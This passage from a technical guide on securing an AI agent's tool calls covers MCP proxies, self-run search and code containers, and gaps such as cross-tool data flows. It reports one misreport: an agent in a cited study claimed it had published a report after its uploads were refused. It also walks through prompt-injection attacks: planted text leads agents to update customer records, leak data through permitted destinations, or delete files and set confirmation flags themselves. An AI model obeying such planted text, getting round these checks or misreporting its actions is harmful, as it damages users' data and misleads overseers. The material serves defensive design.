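The second step is easy to forget because nothing stops working if the old credentials stay valid, but a `shell` command could still use one. The fourth step also covers the subtler mistake of forwarding the customer's token to the server. The server then has to accept that token, so anyone who holds it may be able to bypass the proxy. The proxy should use the customer's token only to identify the customer, and use its own credential to contact the server.

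Once the route is closed, the shop has both a pre-call check and a result check on 5 of its 8 tools: `lookup_order`, `issue_refund`, `shell`, `read_customer` and `update_customer`. With approval requests, only three tools had both. The five tools account for 410 of the 1,000 calls in the earlier sample. The other three tools don't use MCP, so their calls never reach the proxy.

The shop can now turn off OpenAI's approval requests for the database and avoid 85 extra requests in that sample. Before doing so, it should rerun the refuse-everything test, this time with the proxy refusing every call.

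### How well MCP guards have performed in tests

Several research systems go beyond simple rules. The table summarises the results of three of them, all of which come from their own developers.

| System | Test set | Attacks stopped | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARM | 3 attack scenarios written for the test | 3 of 3 | Not measured | Under 1 ms |
| Attested admission | 27,025 tool names and 14,378 forged documents | All | No rate measured | No figure in its evaluation |
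| MCP-Guard | About 1,050 texts, 41% of them attacks | 98.5% on average | About 16.5% on average, by calculation | 456 ms on average |

**ARM** is an MCP proxy with four layers of checks, any of which can refuse a call. Fixed limits block very long arguments and anything that looks like a password or access key. A graph records which earlier results each call draws on, and ARM refuses the call if any of those results came from an untrusted source. A third layer applies limits based on parameter names, and a fourth applies rules written by the operator.

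Chinaei compared ARM with a simpler version that checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session. ARM stopped all three attacks and the simpler version stopped none. But each scenario was built to require a feature that only ARM has, and the test used no language model, so it shows that the features work but not how often ARM would stop real attacks.

Some of ARM's rules would also cause trouble for the shop. It limits fields with names such as `note` to 100 characters, so it would refuse a long delivery note. After any refusal, it also refuses the next call, in case the agent is passing on what it learned from the first one. As published, the rule seems to count this second refusal as a new one, so it would block every later call too.

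ARM's graph contains only the calls ARM can observe. In the shop's case, the planted text came from `web_search`, which ARM can't observe, so the graph would have no record of the untrusted page that led to the `update_customer` call.

**Attested admission** limits which servers an agent may use. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes it as part of a product from Metere's own company. The server publishes a signed document that states its identity and the sensitivity of the data it may handle. Before any call, the agent's software checks the signature against a fixed set of trusted keys. It then allows only the tools on a list for that server, even if the server offers others.

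Putting a proxy in front of MCP servers addresses a neglected problem. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) found that most MCP defences concentrate on tools, with gaps in the host application, the network connection and the supply of servers.

Metere used a language model to generate tool names and documents that might get past the checks, and the system rejected them all. Exact matching and digital signatures should reject such inputs, so the test mainly shows that the code has no obvious mistakes. That is still useful, because earlier testing had found that the system could accept a document from the wrong server. Metere fixed this by adding permitted hosts to the signed text.

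Few shops can use the signed documents yet, because public MCP servers don't publish them. Metere's own Gmail connection skips that check and relies on a signed extension and the list of tools. The list is the part the shop can copy today. The system also doesn't inspect data passing through an approved connection, so the shop would still need its rule about customer numbers.

Xing, Qi and colleagues (2025) built MCP-Guard, a proxy that tries to recognise attacks from their wording. It first looks for known patterns, then uses a neural network trained to detect attacks, and finally uses a language model. They put together a set of 5,258 texts, used four fifths of it for training, and tested the proxy on the rest.

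Xing and colleagues report accuracy and recall (the share of attacks caught), from which the false-alarm rate can be calculated. If *s* is the share of attacks in the test, *a* the accuracy and *r* the recall, the false-alarm rate *f* is

*f* = 1 − (*a* − *s* × *r*) / (1 − *s*).

With *s* = 0.409, the first two stages caught 94% of attacks with about 3% false alarms and took 49 milliseconds. Adding the language model raised the average recall to 98.5%, but also raised false alarms to about 16.5%. The false alarm rate varied widely by model: it was about 6% with Llama 3 8B and about 42% with Llama 2 13B.

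Even a 6% false alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 texts are attacks, the Llama 3 version would catch about 99 of them and raise about 5,800 false alarms, so fewer than 2 in 100 alarms would be real. The rate for the shop's data could also be quite different, because the harmless texts in the test were tool descriptions, not customer records.

Published false-alarm rates can also depend on what developers count as a false alarm. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited their own system, which can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. Its false-alarm rate was 1.51% if only blocked texts counted and 11.70% if referrals counted too. In the same test, it referred 68.5% of all texts to a person. They conclude that the published figures for MCP defences aren't comparable,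 because each team used its own data and way of counting.

The shop should therefore keep using exact rules to refuse calls. A classifier like MCP-Guard is more useful for reviewing new or changed tool definitions. These reviews are rare, and a false alarm during one takes a few minutes of staff time instead of blocking a customer's request.

### The proxy's own risks

If the proxy fails, every agent that depends on it loses access to the database. The shop can reduce the damage by running more than one copy, but it should not let calls skip the proxy during an outage, because an attacker could then bypass the checks by making the proxy fail.

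The proxy may also hold the credentials for every server behind it, so a break-in could expose them all. Each credential should therefore permit only what the agent needs. The shop's agent, for example, doesn't need to delete customer records.

Using one credential for everyone also makes changes harder to trace. The database's log will show the proxy as the author of every change, so the shop can identify the customer only from the proxy's log. Errico and colleagues recommend separate credentials for each user where the server supports them. They also mention a bug in the MCP service of the software company Asana that exposed data across customer accounts. A proxy that stores results to save time could cause a similar leak unless it keeps each customer's data separate.

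A shop that doesn't want to run a proxy can pay another company to do it, but that company may then see every argument and result and hold the database credentials. OpenAI advises developers to choose servers run by the service itself, such as Stripe's own server for Stripe payments. It tells them to be especially careful with "aggregators", companies that pass requests on to services they don't operate, and to review how these companies use the data. With two database tools and a handful of rules, the shop is probably better off running a small proxy itself. A company with dozens of servers may find a commercial gateway worth the extra trust, provided the company can still read the rules, export the logs and revoke the gateway's credentials.

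## Replacing hosted search and code execution with tools you run

The shop can't put a proxy in front of `web_search` or `code_interpreter`, because the request contains no server address to change. To check these calls, the shop has to replace OpenAI's tool with an equivalent that it runs itself. The model then makes an ordinary function call, which runs only when the shop's program executes it.

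### A search tool that the shop runs

A function tool replaces hosted web search by sending the query to a commercial search service and returning the results. A company with several agents could instead offer the search as an MCP server behind its proxy.

The new tool can be narrower than the original. The shop only needs couriers' notices, so the model can pick a courier and a region from fixed lists while the program writes the query:

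```python
@function_tool(tool_output_guardrails=[check_notices])
def courier_notices(courier: Courier, region: Region) -> str:
    query = f"{courier.value} delivery delays {region.value}"
    results = [r for r in search_service(query)
               if host(r["url"]) in COURIER_SITES]
    return json.dumps([
        {"title": r["title"], "url": r["url"],
         "snippet": r["snippet"][:600]} for r in results[:6]])
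```

The model can no longer put a customer's phone number into a query. With 10 couriers and 100 regions, there are only 1,000 possible queries, so one query can carry at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits of information, and a ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits.

The function copies only three named fields from each result because search services return different fields. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026), which compares several services, notes that Brave's results include extra snippets that the agent also reads. A check written for another service's results could miss the text in those snippets.

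If the tool also fetches pages, it does so from inside the shop's network. It must therefore refuse internal addresses and check every redirect.

### Removing the original

If `web_search` stays in the request, the model can use either search tool, but the shop can check only one. Planted text could steer the model towards the unchecked one.

Moving other parts of the agent onto the shop's machines doesn't remove the hosted tool. In one example in OpenAI's documentation, the agent runs its commands in a self-hosted environment but still lists `web_search` among its tools. Similarly, a shop that removes `code_interpreter` but leaves a hosted shell still lets the model run programs on OpenAI's servers. On Claude, the newer versions of web search include code execution.

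After the change, the shop can ask the agent for tomorrow's weather and confirm that the response contains no `web_search_call`.

### How Claude Desktop divides search and fetching

A company using Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, can easily misjudge what its own rules cover. The company can run the app with a model from another provider, such as Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic says the inference provider then runs web search, while the app itself fetches pages in ordinary chats and in Cowork, its mode for longer office tasks. The app checks each fetch, including redirects, against the company's list of allowed hosts and refuses every fetch if the list is empty.

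The list of allowed websites doesn't apply to search. Even if a company allows only two sites, the agent can still send queries to the provider and read results from others. In the app's coding sessions, the agent can also fetch pages from unlisted hosts. The list only pre-approves hosts there, and in the default mode the app doesn't ask the user before fetching from others.

The company can replace the provider's search with a server built into the app, which uses Brave, Tavily, Exa or the company's own search server. The app then stops offering the provider's search, so the model can search only through the replacement. But an administrator who also adds `WebSearch` to the list of disabled tools disables the replacement too.

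If you replace hosted search with a tool you run, the model provider still sees the queries because its model generates them. The search company receives them too. Brave offers zero data retention only under its enterprise plans, according to its *Getting started*.

### Price, speed and quality

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed web search at $10 per 1,000 calls, plus the tokens (units of text) that the model reads from the results. Brave charged $5 per 1,000 requests, with $5 of free credit each month. In the shop's earlier sample, 350 of every 1,000 tool calls were searches, which gives these monthly fees:

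| Tool calls a month | Searches | OpenAI's search fee | Brave's fee after credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,500 | $35 | $12.50 |
| 100,000 | 35,000 | $350 | $170 |
| 1,000,000 | 350,000 | $3,500 | $1,745 |

Brave's price is fairly typical. Keenable's *Web-search APIs split into two markets*, a compilation of published prices, puts most search services for agents at $5 to $8 per 1,000 requests.

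Extra input tokens could cancel the saving, because each search through a function tool needs another request to the model, which processes the conversation again. If the conversation is 5,000 tokens long, 35,000 searches add 175 million input tokens. With GPT-6.2 Sol, these would cost $17.50 at OpenAI's cached rate but $350 at the full rate. Hosted search may incur some of the same charges, so the shop should try both and compare the total bills.

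Even if the shop saves the full $180 a month on 100,000 calls, that pays for only a few hours of an engineer's time, and someone has to maintain the tool. The better reason to replace hosted search is that the shop can then check the calls.

The delay varies by service. In September 2026, Openbenchmarks measured an average of about 0.6 seconds for Brave and 1.88 seconds for Tavily's basic search, according to Parallel (2026), which sells a search service itself. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI products, measured 0.91 seconds for Exa's fast search and 2.10 seconds for its automatic search. Hosted search takes time too, so switching may add little more than the extra trip between the model and the shop's program.

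Search services vary in quality, and a higher price doesn't guarantee better results. Artificial Analysis tests them by giving a model hard research questions and a different search service each time. In its data of 27 November 2026, the model scored between 68 and 86 with a search service and 33 without one. One service that scored 82 cost $4.63 in search fees per 1,000 tasks, while the one that scored 68 cost $61.15. These scores are a poor guide to whether hosted search is better, because Artificial Analysis tests OpenAI's hosted search in a single API call but uses a loop for the other services.

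*Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches more directly at the delivery company DoorDash. The team tested five models with the providers' own search and then with an MCP gateway to outside services. On short factual questions, hosted search was right 87.7% of the time and the gateway's best service 86.1%. On questions about recent facts, hosted search had a larger lead, 72.6% to 68.0%. This matters for the shop because courier notices are recent facts. However, the models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old, and the gateway was the team's own.

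The gateway also stored results for reuse. When the team replayed the same 500 queries, 99.4% needed no new search. On DoorDash's real retail queries, reuse cut the cost of search by a factor of only 1.22. The shop might save more because its tool has just 1,000 possible queries, but it would have to discard stored notices quickly.

No service is best for every query. *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) compared Tavily, Brave and DuckDuckGo on 200 questions. The services tied on many of them, and the type of question did not predict which service would do best on the rest. The shop should therefore try a few services on its own past searches, with personal data removed.

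The shop would also lose some features by replacing the tool. Hosted search can attach citations to an answer. With its own tool, the shop would have to pass each page's address to the model and check that the answer cites the right one. On Claude, it would also lose Anthropic's built-in filtering of search results.

### Running the model's code in a container

The shop can replace `code_interpreter` with a function tool that takes the model's program as an argument and runs it in a container on the shop's own machine. A pre-call check can inspect the program before it runs, but the text doesn't fully determine what the program will do. For example, `open(path)` opens whatever file `path` names when that line runs.

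No checker can decide for every program whether it will send data. Suppose one could, and we took a program that sends nothing and added a last line that sends a message. The new program would send the message only if the original finishes, so the checker could also determine whether the original finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs. A checker can refuse every program it can't analyse, but it would then refuse many useful ones.

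As with a script started from `shell`, checks on tool calls don't cover what the program does once it is running. The container's limits therefore have to do most of the work. This command runs a Python program with no network access:

```bash
docker run --rm -i --network none --read-only \
  --tmpfs /tmp:size=64m --user 1000:1000 --cap-drop ALL \
  --memory 512m --pids-limit 64 \
  python:3.13-slim timeout 30 python -
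```

The program can write only to a small temporary folder, has no special privileges and stops after 30 seconds. It can't read the shop's files or passwords, because the command doesn't put any in the container. Anthropic's *Security model* recommends several of the same limits, including a read-only file system and an ordinary user account.

These limits also apply to anything the program starts, which a check on the program's text does not cover. Anthropic says the file and network rules of the sandbox in its coding tool cover scripts and subprocesses as well as the original command.

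Some programs need the network, and a list of allowed domains is a weaker limit than no network access. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, files once left its Cowork product through an approved domain, Anthropic's own API, because the API also accepted uploads to other people's accounts. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. Allowing a domain allows everything a program can do there, so the shop should check what each site accepts as well as who owns it.

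A container shares its host machine's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape. The shop should run the container on a machine that holds nothing valuable, or use stronger isolation such as gVisor, which Anthropic uses for code in its chat product. Isolation also hides activity from security software on the host, so the shop needs to collect logs from the container itself.

For comparison, OpenAI charges $0.03 for a 20-minute session in its smallest container. At 100,000 tool calls a month, the shop would run code about 6,000 times. Using a separate session for each run would cost $180 a month, or as little as $45 if OpenAI bills by the minute with its five-minute minimum. If the agent only needs to add up numbers, a function that adds them is cheaper and safer than either container.

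### Self-hosted session environments

A developer who uses a provider's managed agent service can also move only command execution to their own systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer this, but they differ in where a developer can add checks.

With OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, the developer runs a program called an executor on a machine they choose. The executor connects to OpenAI, receives commands and returns results. OpenAI says the developer's application manages this connection "without forwarding each command". The developer controls the machine's files and network, but the application cannot block a command or edit the command's output.

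Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* uses a *worker*, a program that takes sessions from a queue, runs each tool call and posts the result back. Anthropic supplies ready-made workers, but developers who write their own can check each call before running it and each result before posting it. The feature was still in beta in the autumn of 2026.

In both services, the provider still receives the commands and their results. Both also need a key on the developer's side. OpenAI says code written by the agent can read its key, which only permits connecting environments. Anthropic's key is more sensitive because it also permits submitting results to sessions. If the sandbox runs untrusted code, Anthropic suggests a separate workspace and environment for each group of users who shouldn't have access to other groups' data.

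For the example agent, the function tool with a container is the better choice because it gives the shop both checks without moving the whole agent to a managed service.

### Which tools to replace

The decision depends on what the tool can read, what it can send out and whether a provider setting closes the gap:

1. Keep the hosted tool if it reads only material that the developer controls and can't send data beyond the provider.
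2. If it can do more, look for a provider setting that blocks the harmful route. Keep the hosted tool if a test confirms that the setting works.
3. Otherwise, replace the tool, or remove it if the agent can manage without it.

"What it can send out" includes anything the model can put in the arguments, such as a customer's address in a search query.

| Tool | What it can read | What it can send out | Do provider settings suffice? | Decision |
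|---|---|---|---|---|
| `file_search` | Manuals and policies that the shop uploaded | Nothing beyond OpenAI | Yes, if only trusted staff can upload files | Keep |
| `web_search` | Public pages, including planted text | Search queries | No, because domain filters don't check queries | Replace |
| `code_interpreter` | Data and files that the agent gives it | Whatever its network access allows | Only if the network is off and the shop doesn't need to check the output | Replace |

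The last decision is the most evenly balanced. A shop that runs harmless calculations in a hosted container with no network access gains little from running its own container. The example shop replaces the hosted tool because it wants to check the output and keep full logs.

Once the shop has added both replacements and removed the originals, 7 of its 8 tools have a pre-call check and a result check. Those 7 tools account for 820 of the 1,000 calls in the sample. The other 180 go to `file_search`, where the shop still depends on OpenAI's settings and on being careful about what it uploads.

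Those checks can still approve the wrong thing. `courier_notices` can confirm that a notice came from a courier's website, but not that the notice is true. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti et al., 2026) describes a similar limit in its own control system, which can establish that the required evidence is present and where it came from, but not that a decision based on it is correct.

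A correct approval can also go out of date. Bhadane and colleagues describe an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000. It approves one for $4,800, but a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200 before the payment goes out. The shop has the same problem if a manager approves a refund in the morning and the courier delivers the missing parcel at noon. `issue_refund` should therefore look up the order again immediately before it pays.

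## What stays uncovered

The shop can check every call to 7 of its 8 tools, before and after the call runs, if it puts a proxy in front of the customer database and uses its own tools for search and code execution. An attack can still succeed if each call passes its check. Most of the remaining gaps lie between two calls, inside a server that has already accepted a call, or on machines the shop can't inspect.

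### Data that moves from one tool to another

Whatever a tool returns goes into the model's context, where it can affect any later call. Suppose a staff member uploads a supplier's product manual that contains planted text. A customer asks about a warranty, `file_search` returns the planted passage, and the model calls `update_customer`. If OpenAI runs the database connection, both calls can happen within one request. The proxy receives the update but not the passage, and the shop's program receives the record of both calls too late to stop either.

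*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, describes a related problem it calls cross-primitive escalation. An attacker uses an agent's read permission to trigger an action that writes. Checking the safety of each tool separately doesn't reveal this.

With 8 tools, there are 8 × 7 = 56 possible flows, in which the result of one tool affects a call to another. A guard can judge a flow only if it has the earlier result before the later call runs. The table shows how many flows meet that condition, assuming the proxy keeps a record of each customer's recent calls.

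| Flow | OpenAI runs the database connection | The shop's program runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Between the five local tools | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| From the database to a local tool | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| From a local tool to the database | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Between the two database tools | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| From `file_search` to another tool | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| From another tool to `file_search` | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
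| **Total** | **37 of 56** | **49 of 56** |

Running the database connection in the shop's program is therefore the best partial remedy. Every database call then waits for the program, which already has the record of what came before. The remaining seven flows all end in `file_search`, whose queries go only to OpenAI. The shop should test whether the record of a file search includes the passages the model read, since a list of file names would be much less useful.

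Even a guard with access to both ends of a flow can't determine which text led the model to make the call. The shop therefore needs a broad rule, such as holding every change of address in a conversation that has used a recently uploaded document. Tracking each piece of data as it moves is more precise. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) describes one system that does this, CaMeL, which separates planning from execution and attaches permissions to each value. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. But this kind of tracking works only if the data passes through the developer's software. A hosted tool puts its result straight into the model's context, so the software can't attach permissions to it.

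The shop can also remove one end of a flow. Answering questions about manuals doesn't require `update_customer`, so the shop could give those questions to a separate agent with no access to the database.

### A call without its conversation

Suppose customer C-881 asks the agent to change a phone number, and the agent calls `update_customer`. In another conversation, C-881 asks about a late parcel, and planted text leads the agent to make the same call. The proxy receives identical messages in both cases, although only the first call is legitimate.

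Any rule that uses only the message must make the same decision whenever the message is the same. If 2 out of 1,000 calls with identical messages are malicious, the rule can either allow all 1,000 or refuse them all, including the 998 that customers wanted. A better classifier wouldn't help, because the difference isn't in the message. Gaire and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary firewalls, which can't inspect the intent behind an MCP message.

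The shop could send the proxy a copy of the conversation, but the proxy would need a language model to interpret it, and the planted text might steer that model too. Sending the copy would also give another program more of the customer's personal data. If OpenAI runs the connection, the copy would lack the results of hosted calls from the current request.

It is better to give the proxy one reliable fact from outside the conversation. For example, the shop's website could have a button labelled "Change my details". When the customer presses it, the program would issue a token that permits one update within the next ten minutes. All other tokens would permit only reading. Planted text can't press the button, so the call in the second conversation would fail.

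The button confirms that the customer wants a change, but not which change. An attacker could still try to alter the new number while a genuine request is under way. The shop already avoids this problem for addresses by having the customer confirm the change on the website.

### Approved destinations and unapproved contents

An agent in a sandbox with no network access can still leak data if another program sends requests on its behalf. Singh and Srinivasa tested this with a coding agent that had to upload a status report. A guard checked the agent's proposed calls, a sandbox blocked its network access, and a *mediator* outside the sandbox delivered the requests that the guard approved. The attacks used planted text to try to make the agent disclose a secret or change a protected file.

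For an upload, the guard could read the destination and the contents, while the sandbox could detect only where the connection was going. For a shell command, the guard had the command's text, but the sandbox controlled which files and network addresses it reached.

The researchers ran a small pilot and then a larger set of tasks:

| Controls | Pilot: attacks that did harm | Pilot: harmless tasks completed | Larger set: attacks that did harm | Larger set: harmless tasks completed |
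|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, plus a filter for secrets | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone prevented all the harm but also stopped every harmless task that needed the network. Adding the mediator let those tasks run again but also allowed some leaks, because the guard approved requests by destination without checking their contents. The filter looked for complete lines from the secret file, so it missed two requests that contained only part of a line.

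In a follow-up, the mediator accepted only a few exact messages. It rejected both attacks, but it also rejected both harmless uploads because the agent had written a line break differently. A version that ignored such formatting differences accepted the harmless uploads and still rejected the attacks. The test covered only two runs of each task and one permitted message, so it shows that a strict rule about contents can work, but not that it would work for more varied messages.

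These are small studies of a single local model on tasks the researchers wrote themselves, and they include no hosted tools. The mechanism still applies to the shop. The container that runs the model's code has no network access, but its output goes back to the model, which can copy it into a permitted call. The shop should therefore restrict what each field of a call can contain, as well as where the call goes. A phone number field, for example, should accept only a phone number.

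The follow-up also shows why a shop shouldn't rely on the agent's account of what it did. After each of the four refusals under the exact rule, the agent claimed it had published the report. Singh and Srinivasa learned what had really happened by checking what the receiving server got.

### What a server does after it accepts a call

A proxy can check the request to an MCP server and the reply, but not what the server does in between. The server might read other records, contact other services or keep a copy of the data, and then return an ordinary reply.

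A digital signature proves who published a piece of software, not what the software does. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a correctly signed MCP tool that leaked confidential data in requests to a service it was allowed to use. They tested it against MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that limits the files and destinations a tool can reach. (It is unrelated to the MCP-Guard proxy that Xing and colleagues built.) With its network controls on, MCPGuard-Dynamic blocked transfers to an unlisted destination in every trial, but it missed the leak to the permitted service in every trial of all seven configurations. In a separate test of 91 variants, a list of allowed destinations stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's server but none of the 20 that used a permitted destination.

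Their remedy, *germline execution*, limits the data that a tool receives. It works as follows:

1. The system starts the tool in a sealed process that never receives any user data.
2. For each call, it works out which items each destination is allowed to receive.
3. It makes a temporary copy of the process for each different set of items and gives each copy only its own set.
4. It delivers a request to a destination only from the copy that holds the right items.
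5. It deletes the copies after the call.

Hidden code may still run, but it can only send data that the destination could already have. The researchers detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, while the alternatives they tested leaked data in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. Calls that needed a single copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds.

The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the copies can't escape their confinement and that the original process contains no user data. Someone also has to label every item and decide which destinations may receive it. Above all, the system has to run the tool itself, so it can't help with a server on another company's machines.

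For a remote server, the main protection is to send less data. If the tool needs an order number and a postcode, the proxy can remove the customer's name and email address. The shop can also compare its proxy's log of approved `update_customer` calls with the database's own log of changes. A change with no matching call means that either the server made a change the proxy hadn't approved or someone reached the database another way. This comparison won't reveal data that the server only read and passed on, but it takes little work and may catch unwanted changes within minutes.

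### Asking a person from behind the proxy

Sometimes a proxy should hold a call until a person has decided whether to allow it. MCP has a feature for this called *elicitation*, in which a server asks the user for information through the client. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) describes two modes. In form mode, the user fills in structured fields. In URL mode, meant for sensitive interactions, the server directs the user to a web page. Since a proxy looks like a server to the client, it could use either mode to ask, "Do you want to change your address to 4 Mill Lane?"

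The question reaches a person only if the client relays it, and a provider-run client may not. Anthropic says its MCP connector supports only tool calls from the MCP specification, which rules out elicitation. OpenAI's support is harder to establish. As of 31 July 2026, Zuplo's *OpenAI Responses API mcp tool*, a compatibility page from an API gateway vendor, lists the client's protocol version as "not published". A developer should therefore assume OpenAI's client doesn't relay elicitation unless a test shows it does. The test needs only a dummy tool that asks a question and does nothing unless it gets an answer.

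Some gateways, such as AWS's gateway for MCP servers, can pass these questions along. With protocol versions up to November 2025, the developer has to turn on sessions and response streaming first. From the July 2026 version onwards, neither is necessary, because the question and answer travel in separate rounds of requests and replies. But a gateway can't help if the client at the end of the chain has no way to show the question.

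If elicitation isn't available, the proxy can refuse the call and ask for confirmation through a channel that doesn't involve the client, such as the shop's website. With OpenAI, the shop can also leave approval requests on for a few high-risk tools and have its own program contact a member of staff. Anthropic's connector and xAI's remote MCP tools have no approval requests, so only the first of these options is available with them.

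### When the server and the application each rely on the other

The MCP specification doesn't define whether a server should proceed or refuse when it can't ask a person for confirmation. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) describes a published database server with a tool that deletes a whole database. The tool requests confirmation through elicitation, but if the application doesn't support elicitation, the tool deletes the database without confirmation. By default, several popular applications and SDKs neither relay the server's request to the user nor ask for confirmation themselves. These include the OpenAI Agents SDK, for MCP servers that it connects to locally.

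Yao and colleagues measured how common this is by reading source code on both sides. They took 1,000 server repositories from the official MCP registry, the 200 with the most GitHub stars and 800 chosen at random. They called a tool destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two language models from different companies classified a sample of 366 tools, and a third settled their disagreements. The final sample contained 269 destructive tools.

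An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%). This includes about 20% that carry an *annotation*, a label that warns the application that the tool is destructive. About another 9% require a confirmation flag, but the model can set it itself. Fewer than 1% request confirmation from a person by default.

Even the few tools that use elicitation often run without it. Of 168 destructive tools that prompted the user by default, 130 still ran when the application couldn't relay the prompt. Thirty simply ran, and the other 100 relied on a flag that the model could set.

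Of 41 popular open-source applications and SDKs, 32 had no approval step by default. These were 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 SDKs. Of the other nine applications, seven asked the user before ordinary calls, one decided based on annotations, and one used a language model to classify calls.

One server skips its own confirmation because, according to its documentation, MCP clients already control destructive calls. SDK developers usually leave approval to whoever builds the application. Twelve of the 16 SDKs have an approval option or a hook that developers could use to build one. The OpenAI Agents SDK has an approval option, although its JavaScript documentation from April 2026 listed none for application-run MCP connections. Teams using an older version may need to check whether it has one.

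The researchers then paired each destructive tool with each application and found that no one would have to approve a call in 60.7% of the pairs. This is mostly because 16 of the applications have no approval step. Those 16 account for 64% of the pairs, and the servers request approval or refuse the call in only about 3 percentage points of that. When the researchers included the SDKs, the share of pairs without approval rose to 74.9%.

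In a live test of such a pair, the user asked an agent to delete one note, while planted text contained an instruction to delete another as well. Of the five inexpensive models tested, one never deleted the second note. The other four deleted it in 479 of 960 runs, with individual models ranging from 10 to 215 of their 240 runs. A confirmation flag gave little protection. When the planted text didn't mention the flag, models that attempted the deletion still set it themselves in 127 of 169 cases.

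Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if one side changed its behaviour. The figures below are for the 25 applications. The last column shows the share of pairs in which the user would have to answer a question about a tool that the software wrongly treated as destructive.

| Change | Destructive tool runs without approval | Server refuses | User asked about a non-destructive tool |
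|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every application relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every application asks unless an annotation marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's approval | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying elicitation everywhere would achieve little because so few tools use it. Asking before every tool not marked as safe would close most of the gap, but users would have to answer many more questions. The remaining 5.4% came mostly from tools mislabelled as read-only or non-destructive. That figure is too low because the software that searched the repositories missed many destructive tools. Correcting for these raises it to at least 10.6% across all applications and SDKs.

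The extra questions may not help if users stop reading them. How many a user would see depends on how often the agent calls each tool, which the study didn't measure, and on how well the tools are annotated. Anthropic encourages good annotation by rejecting servers from its directory if their tools lack a read-only or destructive label, and it says missing labels account for 30% of rejections. An application should rely on these labels only when they come from a trusted server, because a malicious server can mark any tool as safe.

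The 60.7% depends heavily on which applications the researchers chose. When they added seven closed-source applications, which they assessed from documentation instead of code, the figure fell to 47.5%. The study describes default settings, which users can change, and it counts pairs of tools and applications, not real calls. Two people checked a sample of 60 classifications and agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58 of them, though they thought the models had labeled some reversible actions as destructive.

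None of the 41 applications and SDKs was a provider-run client, so these figures don't describe connections that OpenAI or Anthropic runs. The figures matter most to developers who move a connection into the application and so lose OpenAI's default approval requests.

### The provider's own isolation

A developer who uses a hosted tool also depends on the provider to keep one customer's data and programs apart from another's. Neither a proxy nor a check in the developer's program can test whether the provider does this.

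The CIRCLE benchmark was an early attempt to test hosted code tools from outside. Chua (2025), in *Running in CIRCLE?*, sent 1,260 requests to each of seven OpenAI and Google models that could run code on the providers' servers. The requests were for programs that would use a lot of processing time, memory or disk space. Sixty were plain requests, and the other 1,200 presented similar tasks as ordinary work. A separate language model then classified what happened.

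The models rarely refused, with rates ranging from 0.5% for GPT-4.1 to 7.1% for o4-mini, which still completed the largest share of tasks (70.2%). Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview ran out of time on 65.1% of attempts. At the time, Google documented a 30-second limit, but Chua couldn't find an equivalent figure for OpenAI.

These results measure how readily the models run demanding programs more than how strong the isolation is. Chua kept the requests within the usual limits of such tools, and a completed task could be as harmless as creating a large array that still fitted in memory. A timeout can mean that the provider's limit worked. CIRCLE didn't test whether a program could leave its container or reach another customer's data, and the models it covered are now old. The judge, GPT-4.1, was also one of the models tested.

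Chua's point about visibility still applies because the code runs on the provider's infrastructure, where the developer can't measure its resource use or inspect how the container works. If data left the container over the network, the provider might be able to detect it, but the developer would have no traffic to examine.

There are still good reasons to trust the provider. A large provider can employ specialists in container isolation, watch for attacks across all its customers and repair a hosted container for everyone at once. A small shop might forget to update its own container for months. When Anthropic fixed the file leak from Cowork, for example, its customers didn't each have to devise a fix. For a shop without a security engineer, OpenAI's container may well be safer than its own.

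The drawback is that a single flaw can affect every customer, and they may have to rely on the provider to tell them about it. The shop can limit the damage by giving hosted tools only the data they need. A program that calculates average delivery times needs dates and regions, but not names or addresses.

The shop can also plant *canaries*, fake records that exist only to reveal a leak. It might create a fictional customer with an email address that appears nowhere else. If a message arrives at that address, someone has obtained the record. Using a different address in the database, the uploaded manuals and the files given to a code tool would show which set of data leaked. Canaries wouldn't show how the data leaked, and a thief who never uses the address would go unnoticed, but they are one of the few tests the shop can run without the provider's help.

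### What published analyses place beyond MCP's reach

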